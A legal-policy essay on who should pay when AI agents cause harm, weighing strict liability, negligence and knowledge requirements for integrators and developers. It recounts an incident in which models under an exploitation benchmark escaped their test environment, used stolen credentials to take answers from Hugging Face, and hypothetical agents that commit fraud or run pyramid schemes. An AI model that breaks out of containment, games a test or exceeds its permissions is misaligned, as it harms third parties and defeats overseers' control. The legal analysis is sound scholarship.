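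The argument from profit goes further. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine on an English road had set fire to a haystack. Ramakrishnan quotes the court's view that the owner of a profitable machine ought to compensate the people it harms, and that a machine whose earnings cannot cover its damage is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". By this reasoning, the firm that takes the fees should also pay for the harm to strangers. It can spread the cost by charging all its customers a little more, whereas the supplier bears the whole loss at once. The weakness is that the customer also gains from the agent, as does a developer that sells access to the model, so the argument supports charging them too.

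Porcaro mainly argues that strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care looks like, as they would under negligence. Others think he exaggerates the difficulty. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who says courts need not always "pierce the black box." If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

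Ramakrishnan would apply the same inference in negligence law. When a model behaves much as a criminal would, or plainly defies legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the defendant to prove that it was not negligent. Either version would help the supplier, because breaking into a stranger's computer is a very clear example of such behavior.

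But the inference is much stronger against a developer than against an integrator. If a model attacks strangers, its developer has probably skipped a test that would have revealed the tendency or released the model despite knowing about it. The integrator may have run sensible checks on a model whose developer concealed the problem. It could prove this and win, leaving the supplier $5 million short. This is the case in which strict liability and a generous form of negligence give different results, because only strict liability would make the integrator pay.

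The last argument is that strict liability discourages firms from selling agents whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that each installation of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $5 million break-in, even with every reasonable precaution. The expected harm is $5,000 a year. The firm and the customer together gain $3,000 a year from using the agent instead of the next best method. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the remaining risk, so it sells the agent, and each installation leaves society $2,000 a year worse off. Under strict liability, the price must cover the $5,000, so the customer doesn't buy the agent.

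Economists would say that strict liability controls how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Negligence is poor at controlling the amount because courts examine how a firm built and tested its agent but rarely ask whether a particular customer needed one.

The example assumes that someone can estimate the $5,000. A firm that has never imagined its agent breaking into anything will not include that risk in its price, whatever the liability rule. The effect must instead come from insurers who see claims across many firms, the first few lawsuits, or founders who know in general that models have abilities nobody has told them about. The argument is therefore weakest for the most innocent integrators and stronger for those who at least suspect that they don't know everything their product can do.

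### Benefits that go to strangers

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a firm under strict liability pays for all the harm it causes but is not paid for all the good it does, because some of the benefits go to people outside the deal. Economists call these external benefits. If, in the example above, each well-maintained machine also saves its neighbours $4,000 a year because viruses can no longer spread from it, each installation brings total benefits of $7,000 against $5,000 of expected harm. The customer still will not pay a price that includes the $5,000, so strict liability prevents a sale that would benefit society overall and that a negligence rule would allow.

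The same pressure can change how a product behaves even if its maker decides to sell it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely a chatbot should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. He also thinks it likely that liability has driven some vaccines off the market, which is a difficulty for the reasoning in *Powell v Fall*.

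One reply is to keep strict liability and pay for the external benefits separately. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that produce them. In the example, a subsidy of $4,000 per installation would restore the sale. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't reduce the incentive to refuse risky questions, because even a heavily subsidised company would lose money on each risky answer and nothing on a refusal. The subsidy would have to reward particular behaviour in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to design that well.

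His argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but it is about developers and is somewhat weaker when applied to integrators. He says the objection is strongest for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, because nobody can foresee or charge for everything people do with them. The 20-person firm sells one product for one job to paying customers, so it probably collects a larger share of the benefits than a developer does. It can also describe its risks to an insurer more easily. The objection remains serious for integrators whose work helps many people who never pay, such as a charity offering free medical advice.

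A victim might also wonder why they should pay for the public's benefits. Ramakrishnan accepts that the tort system may leave some victims uncompensated to avoid suppressing a valuable activity. He sees a case for the government compensating people injured by AI, but thinks it would be wasteful to make them win a lawsuit first.

### Would Weil's proposal reach an integrator?

Weil has made the most developed proposal for strict liability for AI. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by him, listed three parts: strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation, for risks that nobody can insure. Weil wants punitive damages because a catastrophic accident could do more damage than any company can pay for afterwards, so the threat of compensation alone would not be a deterrent.

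*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, says courts could treat "training and deploying" AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as abnormally dangerous, or state legislatures could direct them to. The word "deploying" matters here because the firm trained nothing but arguably deployed a system with properties it could neither predict nor control. Its ignorance is fairly good evidence that those properties were unpredictable.

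Most of the writing about the proposal, however, is about developers. Weil's own article in *Noema* says that AI developers should pay for what they screw up. The *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a bill that would hold developers of frontier models strictly liable. Porcaro would include more companies, letting a victim collect the whole loss from either the company that hosts a model or the one that uses it, and an integrator could be both.

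Under existing doctrine, two firms with the same product and the same ignorance would, oddly, get opposite results depending on where the software runs. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally applied the abnormal-danger rule to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell or distribute them. A firm that runs the agent on its own servers and sends it into customers' systems resembles the blaster. If customers download the agent and run it themselves, the firm resembles the shop that sold the dynamite, and the blaster is the customer, who may be a small business such as a dental practice. A legislature that wanted to cover integrators would have to include them explicitly.

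It would also have to exclude ordinary products. A furniture shop's customer-service assistant may use the same model as the IT agent. If deploying that model is the dangerous activity, the shop is doing something comparable to blasting whenever its assistant answers a question about a delivery. That is implausible, and the *Restatement (Third)* does not count activities in common use as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects more and more developers to produce highly capable models, which would make even the dangerous ones harder to describe as unusual.

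The law could instead attach liability to an abnormally dangerous capability. Ramakrishnan asks where the line would fall between a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. These capabilities differ in degree, and he thinks drawing the line requires the same judgments about risk that a negligence court would make more openly.

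A rule based on the deployment would avoid much of this. As with public welfare offences, a legislature could define the dangerous category by the tools and freedom a firm gives its agent, which the firm knows about even when it has missed what the model can do. The shop's assistant would be exempt if it can only look up orders, and the IT agent would not. Some products would still be hard to classify, such as an assistant that can issue refunds and run its own scripts. But disputes about these would be easier to settle than disputes about what a model is able to do.

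### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 made this scholarly dispute public. OpenAI (2026) described it in a statement that it updated during its review. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased prototype. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters it uses in public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a route to an internal server for installing software packages.

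The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had begun to contain it before the two companies' teams made contact. Porcaro, citing Reuters, says that nearly a week passed before OpenAI realised it was responsible.

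OpenAI was the developer, and its ignorance was almost the reverse of an integrator's. It knew its models could hack, because the test was meant to measure that, but it did not know what they were doing with the ability. The lawsuits depend on what OpenAI knew. In September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The suit alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*) that the suit has no merit.

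California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI in November. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product". Bonta calls its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Hugging Face is not suing, and its chief executive has asked for $100 million in computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Neither lawsuit asks a court to compensate a victim regardless of fault.

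The September case involves a California statute that could matter to integrators. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the statute, which has been in force since January and bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An integrator modifies or uses a model almost by definition. The statute removes a defense but does not create a claim, so the supplier would still need one of the three routes above, or negligence.

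Soon after the break-in, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Where the law requires intent, a court would look at the AI's intent. OpenAI would be treated as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. Google would be responsible for the actions of Kimi, a Chinese company's open-weight model, if it ran Kimi on its own machines. The 20-person firm would also be liable if it ran the agent itself, regardless of what the model's developer had hidden.

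The post's proposal included criminal liability as well as damages, and many replies objected to that. One commenter would happily make a dog's owner pay for the victim's stitches, but thought it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as if he had done the biting. Others defended negligence even for damages. One argued that when a parked delivery truck rolls down a hill and kills someone, a court asks whether the driver set the brake and the company maintained the truck, and that it should ask similar questions about AI. A commenter on the other side worried that companies will avoid collecting evidence of danger if that evidence could later prove them negligent, especially while nobody has settled what counts as careful behaviour.

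Several people thought OpenAI was already open to a negligence claim. One compared the test to starting a few hundred earthmovers behind a chicken-wire fence and walking away. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the environment and that nobody had known about the flaw. But it had switched off safeguards on models it was urging to attack things, and a jury could easily find that careless. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, want investigators to concentrate on such management decisions, because talk of rogue agents helps the company defend itself. This favours a negligence rule, which gives victims a reason to uncover those decisions. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that victims who need not prove fault have less incentive to investigate and publicise what happened inside the company.

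Negligence might well be enough to hold OpenAI liable, so the incident is a poor test of whether a stricter rule is needed. A sceptic in the LessWrong thread repeatedly asked for a case in which existing remedies would fail. In reply, a commenter imagined a model that spreads copies of itself online and attacks its operators' enemies whenever it predicts that the operators will escape liability. People would run it after hearing rumours and "carefully" avoid knowing too much. The sceptic replied that such an operator would be negligent, possibly criminally so, and he was probably right about anyone who had heard the rumours. His argument is weaker for an operator who had heard nothing, checked what a sensible firm would check, and ran the same model.

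## The case for excusing integrators who did not know

Most people would hesitate to call an operator a criminal if he had heard nothing about a model's dangers and had made the checks a sensible firm makes. The encyclopedia entry *Strict Liability* reports that legal commentators have almost unanimously criticised criminal liability without a guilty mind. Testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Justice Stewart's remark that "the infliction of criminal punishment upon the unaware" had long troubled the administration of justice.

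The critics' argument concerns a human defendant facing punishment. It is unclear how much of it applies to integrators, which are usually companies, or to the running example, in which the supplier wants $5 million rather than a conviction.

### Why blame needs a choice

When a court convicts someone, it takes her money or liberty and also declares that she did wrong. That is why a person can lose a job over a $200 fine for theft but not over a $200 repair bill. Retributivists, who think the state may punish only people who deserve it, say this declaration is fair only if it is true. They add that people do wrong through what they choose, so a court has to ask what the defendant thought she was doing. The founder of the 20-person firm thought she was selling an agent that installed updates and repaired faults. She did not know that it could also break into other people's networks, so a court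 that convicted her of releasing a system that does this would blame her for a decision she did not make.

This argument's implications for carelessness are less clear. Hasnas (2017), in *Reflections on Prince, Public Welfare Offenses, American Cyanamid*, points out that a negligent person who never thought about a danger did not choose to risk it, which gives some reason to doubt that negligence can justify punishment. He sets the doubt aside and follows the *Model Penal Code* in treating negligence as a culpable state of mind. The argument excuses a firm that looked hard for hazards and found none, but whether it also excuses a firm that never looked depends on whether carelessness counts as fault.

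In *Mens Rea and the Supreme Court*, the law professor Herbert Packer (1962) argued that punishing people without regard to their state of mind is both unjust and ineffective. He thought it unjust because the defendant bears the stigma of a conviction without deserving it, and ineffective because the threat of punishment does not deter someone who does not know the facts that make her conduct criminal. The threat of prison might stop a founder who was planning to sell a hacking tool, but not one who believes she is selling a maintenance tool. Nor does convicting her identify a dangerous person whom the state should lock up or reform.

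American courts have not made this a firm rule. Low and Wood (2020) quote Packer's summary that *mens rea* is "not a constitutional requirement, except sometimes". John Stinneford (2012) writes in *Punishment Without Culpability* that the U.S. Supreme Court has called it unjust to punish people who are not culpable but enforces that principle incompletely, mostly through how it reads statutes. Judges probably would not strike down a clearly worded offence with a modest fine, so supporters of the excuse have to persuade legislators.

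### Hart's defence of excuses

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the philosopher H. L. A. Hart also objected to strict criminal liability, but he rejected both of the usual arguments against it.

Hart denied that punishment is fair only if the defendant did something immoral. Every legal system punishes people for breaking rules that merely serve an economic scheme, such as a state monopoly on road transport, and citizens may disagree about whether breaking them is wrong. He thought it fair to punish people who broke such rules voluntarily, but not those who did so by accident or mistake. A ban on releasing unsafe agents might well be a rule of this kind, so the founder could plead her mistake without a debate about whether releasing them is immoral.

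Hart's own argument for excuses compares criminal law with the law on wills, contracts and marriages. These may be set aside if the person was mistaken or under threat, because they would not then express a real choice. He suggested thinking of criminal law, too, as a "choosing system", in which people are told the penalties for certain conduct and decide for themselves. With excuses, people can predict fairly well whether the law will punish them, and their own choices largely determine whether it does. Those who are punished have at least had the satisfaction of doing what they wanted. Without excuses, someone could be jailed for accidentally bumping into a stranger.

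Suppose a statute bans releasing an agent that breaks into other people's systems. If the offence requires knowledge, a founder can read the statute and choose to obey it, whereas without that requirement she may learn from a log file that she has committed a crime, months after her last decision about the product.

Hart also disagreed with the idea, which he traced to Jeremy Bentham, that excuses exist because threats are wasted on people who cannot respond to them. Even if no threat could have influenced a particular defendant, punishing her might still strengthen the threat to others. Some people break the law hoping to pass it off as a mistake, and a court that refused to hear such pleas would deter them. The textbook chapter *Rationale of the Mens Rea Requirement* adds that prosecutors cannot see inside a defendant's mind, so some guilty people go free, and their acquittals may encourage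 others looking for a loophole. Punishing the unaware may also persuade them to give up activities that could injure people.

This is a good answer to Packer. The founder who knew nothing could not have been deterred at the moment of sale, but a founder who expects to be punished whether or not she knows may run more tests beforehand or stay out of the business. Hart accepted that excuses probably make the criminal law less effective, but defended them because they protect the individual against society's demand for as much security as it can get. His defence is stronger than Packer's because it would hold even if strict rules were shown to prevent more break-ins.

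Hasnas makes another version of the ineffectiveness argument. He argues that if care is no defence, careful people leave the trade, and those who remain treat prosecution as a cost of doing business. They may even earn higher profits than conscientious rivals, who spend money on compliance without gaining any legal protection. The 20-person firm might test its agent for six weeks and, after a break-in, face the same conviction as a competitor that tested for an afternoon. But this is a reason to give the careful firm a defence. A due diligence defence or a negligence standard would do that without excusing the competitor merely because it did not know of the hazard.

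### The choice to enter a dangerous trade

Richard Wasserstrom's *Strict Liability in the Criminal Law* (1960) had already partially defended these offences. It argued that a strict rule might make people in a trade more careful, and might keep out those who doubted they could run the business safely. On this view, somebody who enters a trade knowing that a strict rule governs it has made a choice, but has made it before the point the critics examine. The founder chose to sell software that acts unattended on other people's machines, even though she did not choose to release a hacking agent.

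Hart's framework can accommodate some of this, since a strict rule announced in advance tells people what penalties they risk by entering a trade. But without some limit, the same reasoning would justify too much. Everyone who drives has chosen a dangerous activity, yet nobody would convict a careful driver of murder because a child ran out in front of the car. Choosing to run a risk can make it fair to bear some consequences if the harm occurs, though this seems fairer for small consequences than for large ones. The founder's choice of trade might justify a modest fine, but not treating her as though she had planned the break-in.

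Supporters of strict offences also argue, as Justice Jackson did, that a conviction for one carries little blame. Critics can reply that if the state does not mean to blame the firm, it does not need a criminal court. One of the standard objections Hasnas lists is that civil and administrative penalties would enforce the rules just as well. That seems right, but it would help the firm only a little, because the firm would owe a penalty to a regulator instead of a fine to a court, and its ignorance would still not be an excuse.

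Simons (1997), in *When Is Strict Criminal Liability Just?*, distinguishes two senses of "strict liability". An offence is formally strict if the prosecution need not prove fault on some point, and substantively strict if it punishes people who were not at fault. A formally strict offence can still punish almost nobody who is blameless. For example, a statute might punish a firm whose agent breaks into a stranger's system after the firm gave it code execution and unrestricted network access without logging the agent's actions. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone knew the model could hack, but it is hard to think of a careful firm that would be guilty. A retributivist could accept such an offence if its drafters had chosen the conditions well.

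### When the defendant is a company, or the sanction is damages

Hart wanted to protect individuals, and his reasons are weaker for a company. A company can take legal advice, set money aside and adjust its prices for risks that it cannot identify individually. It has also already benefited from the deployment through its fees, and its conviction does not make anyone feel quite the shame that a convicted person feels.

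The size of the company matters, though. Acme Markets, the food chain in *Park*, had about 36,000 employees, and a fine on it was hardly a personal reproach to any of them. In a firm of 20, customers will probably take "the company is guilty" to mean "the founder is guilty", and she may lose her savings with the business. Employees who had no part in the decision may also lose their jobs, but the same happens when a company loses a lawsuit or a large customer, and people do not usually call it punishment. So the argument is much stronger against convicting the founder personally than against fining the firm, and it is weakest against fining a large company.

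The case for excusing unknowing integrators applies least to damages. Hasnas remarks that punishment, "as opposed to compensation", requires an act of will. An award of damages only decides who bears a loss that already exists, and the supplier could predict that loss no better than the founder could. The values that Hart wanted excuses to protect therefore favor the supplier at least as much as the firm.

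Hart's comparison with contracts supports the same conclusion. A person who makes a contract by mistake cannot always escape it, because the law also protects the other party if he honestly took the first person's words at face value. The parallel is loose, since the supplier had no dealings with the firm. But even in contract law, from which Hart drew his argument, a mistake does not excuse someone when an innocent person would bear the loss.

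### Pearson's negligence shield

An argument for excusing firms from damages has to rest on something other than blame. Pearson, in *Whodunit?* (2026), a student article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, offers one based on expertise and incentives. He proposes a "negligence shield" for end users of AI, under which someone using a model when it commits a tort or a crime would not be liable for mere negligence. A claimant or prosecutor would have to prove at least recklessness, which Pearson defines as having thought of the possibility and ignored it.

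His typical beneficiary is an elderly blogger who uses AI to gather stories, perhaps without realising it, and publishes a scandal that the model invented. The shield would not protect a user if they had technical knowledge of AI, if the same model had already done something similar under their supervision, or if they had deliberately picked a model obviously designed to be dangerous, such as a generator of fake pornography.

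Pearson argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to know what to guard against, because AI is new and opaque and even its makers do not fully understand it. In his view, users afraid of liability would avoid many harmless uses because they cannot tell which instructions are risky. He adds that developers can see patterns across all their users and block dangerous requests more precisely. He would therefore move liability for negligent misuse to the companies that develop models and bring them to market. He doubts that this would slow development much, given the profits at stake.

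He also cites *United States v. Cohen*, in which a lawyer filed court papers containing cases that Google's chatbot Bard had made up. The judge thought the lawyer negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but imposed no sanctions because the lawyer had acted in good faith. Sanctions are a punishment, however, so the case suggests leniency in punishment, not that a victim should go without compensation.

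Very little of this helps a commercial integrator. Selling AI agents for a living is good evidence of technical knowledge, so the 20-person firm would probably lose the shield at once. Pearson also says that if one organisation develops a model and another markets it, the one that markets it should be liable, which in the running example is the integrator. A dental practice that bought the agent would be protected, the firm would pay, and the developer of the open-weight model might pay nothing.

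Opacity is the only reason that seems to apply to the firm too, because the firm cannot see inside the model any better than the dentist can. But Pearson makes developers liable even though he says they do not fully understand their models either. Liability in his scheme depends on who can do something about the danger, and the firm can restrict the agent's permissions without understanding the model's weights.

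The harder cases are firms that integrate AI without being in the AI business. Suppose the dental practice's receptionist spends an afternoon connecting an off-the-shelf agent to the booking system. The practice is now a small-scale integrator, but it has no more expertise than Pearson's blogger and did not sell the agent. The reasons for excusing the blogger apply fairly well to the practice.

If the firm behind the product is insolvent, the shield still leaves the supplier unpaid, because the supplier could not collect from a practice that had merely been careless. Pearson also suggests that companies could require users to take a tutorial, which would give them enough knowledge to lose the shield. He sees this as a reason for companies to be open about their products' faults. It would also let a vendor shift a $5 million risk back to a dentist by requiring a 20-minute video.

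### When no human committed the act

A knowledge requirement in criminal cases raises a problem that Hart and Packer did not have to consider, because an AI agent may do everything the statute forbids while nobody at the firm has a guilty mind.

Another commentary on Mondaq imagines a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent starts assigning false billing codes to bring in more money. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but the offender must act "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital did. In a second example, a trading firm's agent that learned from an outdated copy of the US Code manipulates the market in a way that Congress has since expressly banned. The people in both cases were careless at worst, which is not enough for these crimes.

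Convicting the company is no easier. A company can be guilty through its employees' acts, but the Mondaq commentary says that this depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Software has no intent in the ordinary legal sense. Even if a court treated an agent as having intent, lawyers would struggle to prove what it was, because they cannot reliably read an agent's reasons from its internal workings. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* is more confident that the law will adapt, and expects courts to become increasingly willing to treat an agent like an employee and ask whether it acted within its job and partly for the company's benefit. The maintenance agent would meet both conditions, since it broke into the supplier's system to fix a customer's fault. But those conditions were designed to connect a guilty employee to a company, and here no employee is guilty.

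Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a responsibility gap that arises when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. In his example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds some weeks later that it has set up a pyramid scheme, using people it hired online. The law has long dealt with criminals who act through unsuspecting helpers. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently handed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. When an agent uses unsuspecting people in a scheme its user never asked for, no person has planned the crime as Saunders did.

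Krook thinks this liability gap is unjust to victims and bad for deterrence, and proposes strict liability where a risk is common knowledge. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, would rather accept some gap than convict people who are not guilty. She notes that lowering the standard to negligence would not fully close the gap, because negligence also requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

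Sachoulidou has the stronger argument about punishment. If the supplier can recover its $5 million in a civil claim, having nobody to convict only weakens deterrence, and civil claims also deter to some extent. The Mondaq commentary predicts that enforcement agencies will turn to civil statutes for this reason, and notes that some allow double or triple damages. Krook's complaint is much stronger when the victim cannot collect damages.

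Prosecutors have struggled to convict companies for harm caused by their technology, even when there were warnings. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show. Just Security also cites Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire, killing three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the flaw and preferred to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

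Convicting the integrator is harder still if a customer commits the crime. A customer who deliberately turned the maintenance agent on a competitor would be guilty, but the firm would generally be an accomplice only if it meant to help. Just Security contrasts Backpage, whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them, with FedEx, which kept shipping for online pharmacies after several official warnings. Backpage officers were convicted or pleaded guilty, whereas the government dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial. An integrator is therefore fairly safe from conviction as an accomplice even if it knows some customers misuse its product, and safer still if it does not know.

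Repeated warnings can be enough to defeat a plea of ignorance when the defendant controls the danger herself. In *People v. Knoller*, a California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. California's Supreme Court said the question was whether she was aware of endangering life. An integrator that had received 30 reports of its agent scanning strangers' computers would find it just as hard to plead ignorance, though one with no address for reports would find it easier.

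### The firm that never looks

The main objection to a knowledge test is that it can treat the more responsible of two firms worse. Suppose that two firms sell the same agent. One tests it, discovers that it can break into other systems, and adds restrictions that later fail. The other never tests it. After identical break-ins, the first firm has a report proving that it knew of the danger, while the second can truthfully say it had no idea. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a client not to commission such a report.

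The established legal answer is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. This fits the retributive argument well, because a court can blame a person for choosing not to find out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the deep-fryer case described earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It was a civil patent case, but the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law.

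The Court also rejected the lower court's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. It objected that this test would cover people who knew only of a risk and people who had made no active effort to stay ignorant. A rule about untested AI would most need to cover those people.

The 20-person firm might never commission a safety test. If the founder never thought about hacking, she is not wilfully blind, because she had no belief about it and avoided nothing. If she thought there was about a one-in-five chance that the agent could break into other systems, and skipped the test to save $30,000, she is not wilfully blind either, because she did not believe the danger was highly probable. She may be reckless, but an offence that requires knowledge does not cover recklessness. If she was almost certain and simply carried on, she probably escapes liability for that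 offence too, as noted earlier, unless the court applies the *Model Penal Code*'s looser definition of knowledge.

A founder who avoids finding out what her product can do is caught only if she does something that shows it. For example, a testing company might send her a quotation that includes an intrusion test, and she might cross out that line and write that she would rather not have the answer on file. Krook thinks that people who suspect they are part of a crime but deliberately ask no questions might also be guilty through wilful ignorance. A prosecutor would still need evidence of what they suspected, and a founder who writes no such note leaves very little evidence.

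The belief requirement is becoming easier to meet, since a prosecutor can now point to the break-in at Hugging Face. But the founder might admit believing that the model could hack and still sincerely deny thinking it would ever do so on a customer's network without being told to. Whatever she believed, she could also say that she took no step to avoid learning the truth.

A legislature could get around this by making it an offence to sell such an agent without testing it. The founder knows whether she commissioned a test, so the offence could require knowledge and still reach her, and Hart could not object that she had no chance to choose. Sachoulidou discusses a related offence of releasing a learning system without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove what caused a particular harm, but Sachoulidou worries that the offence could hold back useful development and criminalise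 too much conduct. Someone would also have to decide how much testing is enough, and a founder who ran one cheap test and stopped would say that she had complied. To answer her, a court would have to ask what a reasonable firm would have done, which is the question a knowledge test was supposed to avoid.

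## The case for excusing only reasonable ignorance

The rule could also rest entirely on what a reasonable firm would have done. Ignorance would then excuse an integrator only if a reasonable firm in its position would have been ignorant too. A founder who never thought about hacking would be responsible for what she failed to find out, and a founder who ran a single cheap test might be too. A firm that inquired sensibly and still missed the danger would be excused.

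Victims can already claim damages under one version of this rule, ordinary negligence, and regulators can seek fines under another, an offence with a due diligence defence.

### Who has to prove what

In a negligence claim, the supplier has to prove that the firm fell short of reasonable care. Constructive knowledge makes this easier, because the court treats the firm as knowing whatever a reasonable firm would have found out. If the developer disclosed in its published documentation that the model wrote working attacks during testing, the court treats a founder who never opened the file as if she had read it. If the developer recorded this only in an internal memo, the court cannot treat her as knowing it unless ordinary testing would have revealed it.

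Under a due diligence defence, the firm has to prove either that it took due care or that it honestly and reasonably believed in facts that would have made the release innocent. It might form such a belief from a developer's report that the model failed every hacking test. For a true crime, an honest but unreasonable belief can be enough for an acquittal.

In a 1970s Ontario speeding case, which the Supreme Court of Canada discussed in *Sault Ste. Marie*, the driver had trusted a speedometer that turned out to be faulty. One court set aside his conviction because his belief about his speed was reasonable, but a higher court restored it because it considered speeding an offence of absolute liability, which does not allow this defence. An integrator that trusts a developer's mistaken test report is in much the same position.

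Who bears the burden of proof matters less when there is plenty of evidence. Suppose a judge thinks it 70% likely that the firm was careless. The supplier wins its negligence claim, because 70% is more than half. The firm would also be convicted of an offence with a due diligence defence, because it has not shown that it was probably careful. It would be acquitted only if the legislature had made the prosecution prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt. The burden decides the outcome only when there is almost no evidence, as with the small firm that kept no records.

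### The dump beside Cannon Creek

The due diligence defence took its Canadian form in a case about waste disposal. In November 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired Cherokee to dispose of its refuse. Cherokee provided the site, labour and equipment. The site bordered Cannon Creek, and Cherokee buried its springs under rubbish until a steep mound stood within twenty feet of the creek. After the creek became polluted, a court convicted Cherokee. Prosecutors also charged the city, under a statute that covered anyone who discharged, caused or permitted pollution.

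The first judge acquitted the city because Cherokee was an independent contractor and the city had nothing to do with the dumping. A second judge convicted it, holding that the offence was a strict liability offence. A third court quashed the conviction, and a fourth ordered a new trial because the prosecution had not proved that the city had a guilty mind.

Judges had tended to see only two options, and Justice Dickson thought both were bad. If prosecutors had to prove intent or knowledge in every pollution case, most polluters would escape. If they had to prove only the act, courts would convict people who had done nothing wrong. Supporters of this second option, absolute liability, argued that it makes people more careful and spares crowded courts from examining each defendant's state of mind. Dickson replied that nobody had shown that it makes people more careful, and he doubted that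 someone already taking every reasonable precaution would take more. He also thought it saved little work, since judges hear evidence of care anyway at sentencing. He added that fines for such offences, once $20 or $25, could by then run to thousands of dollars.

He found a middle course in Australia, where the High Court had considered a 1941 case about someone who let an unlicensed person drive. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendant knew the driver was unlicensed, but an honest belief on reasonable grounds that the driver had a licence could be a defence. Sayre had suggested something similar in 1933 for public welfare offences punishable by prison.

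The Supreme Court of Canada then divided offences into true crimes, strict liability offences and absolute liability offences. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Public welfare offences fall into the strict liability category unless the legislature uses a word such as "knowingly" or makes clear that proof of the act is enough. So if a Canadian province simply banned releasing agents that break into other people's systems, judges would probably allow a due diligence defence even if the statute didn't mention one.

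The city got a new trial because it had not yet offered any evidence of care. Dickson also explained how to judge a defendant that leaves the work to somebody else, and his test suits integrators very well. The test is whether the defendant could and should have controlled the activity at the point where the pollution occurred. A householder who pays for rubbish collection is not responsible if the collector dumps the rubbish in the river, but a large corporation that gives its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced contractor probably is. He wrote that a city cannot "slough off responsibility by contracting out the work."

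The 20-person firm did not train the model and could not have told the developer how to train it. But the firm could decide which other people's computers the agent could contact. A dental practice that buys the finished agent is more like the householder.

### No prison without fault

Soon afterwards, a British Columbia law tested the limits of absolute liability by making it an offence to drive while banned or suspended, whether or not the driver knew about the ban. The minimum penalty was a prison sentence, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Section 94 BC Vehicle Act Reference*. The province asked its own Court of Appeal whether the law was constitutional, then appealed when the court ruled that it was not.

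In *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that combining absolute liability with imprisonment violates the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people from losing their liberty except in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". Administrative convenience could justify an exception only in conditions such as war, natural disaster or an epidemic. But the court did not accept that absolute liability is unconstitutional in itself, and in *R. v. Pontes (P.)* (1995) it upheld another absolute liability driving offence because the offence carried no risk of prison.

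The 1985 ruling allowed judges to ask whether the offence itself was just. Frank Iacobucci, then a senior official and later a member of the court, recalls in *Some Reflections on Re BC Motor Vehicle Act* (2011) that many people had expected the Charter's phrase to cover only fair procedure.

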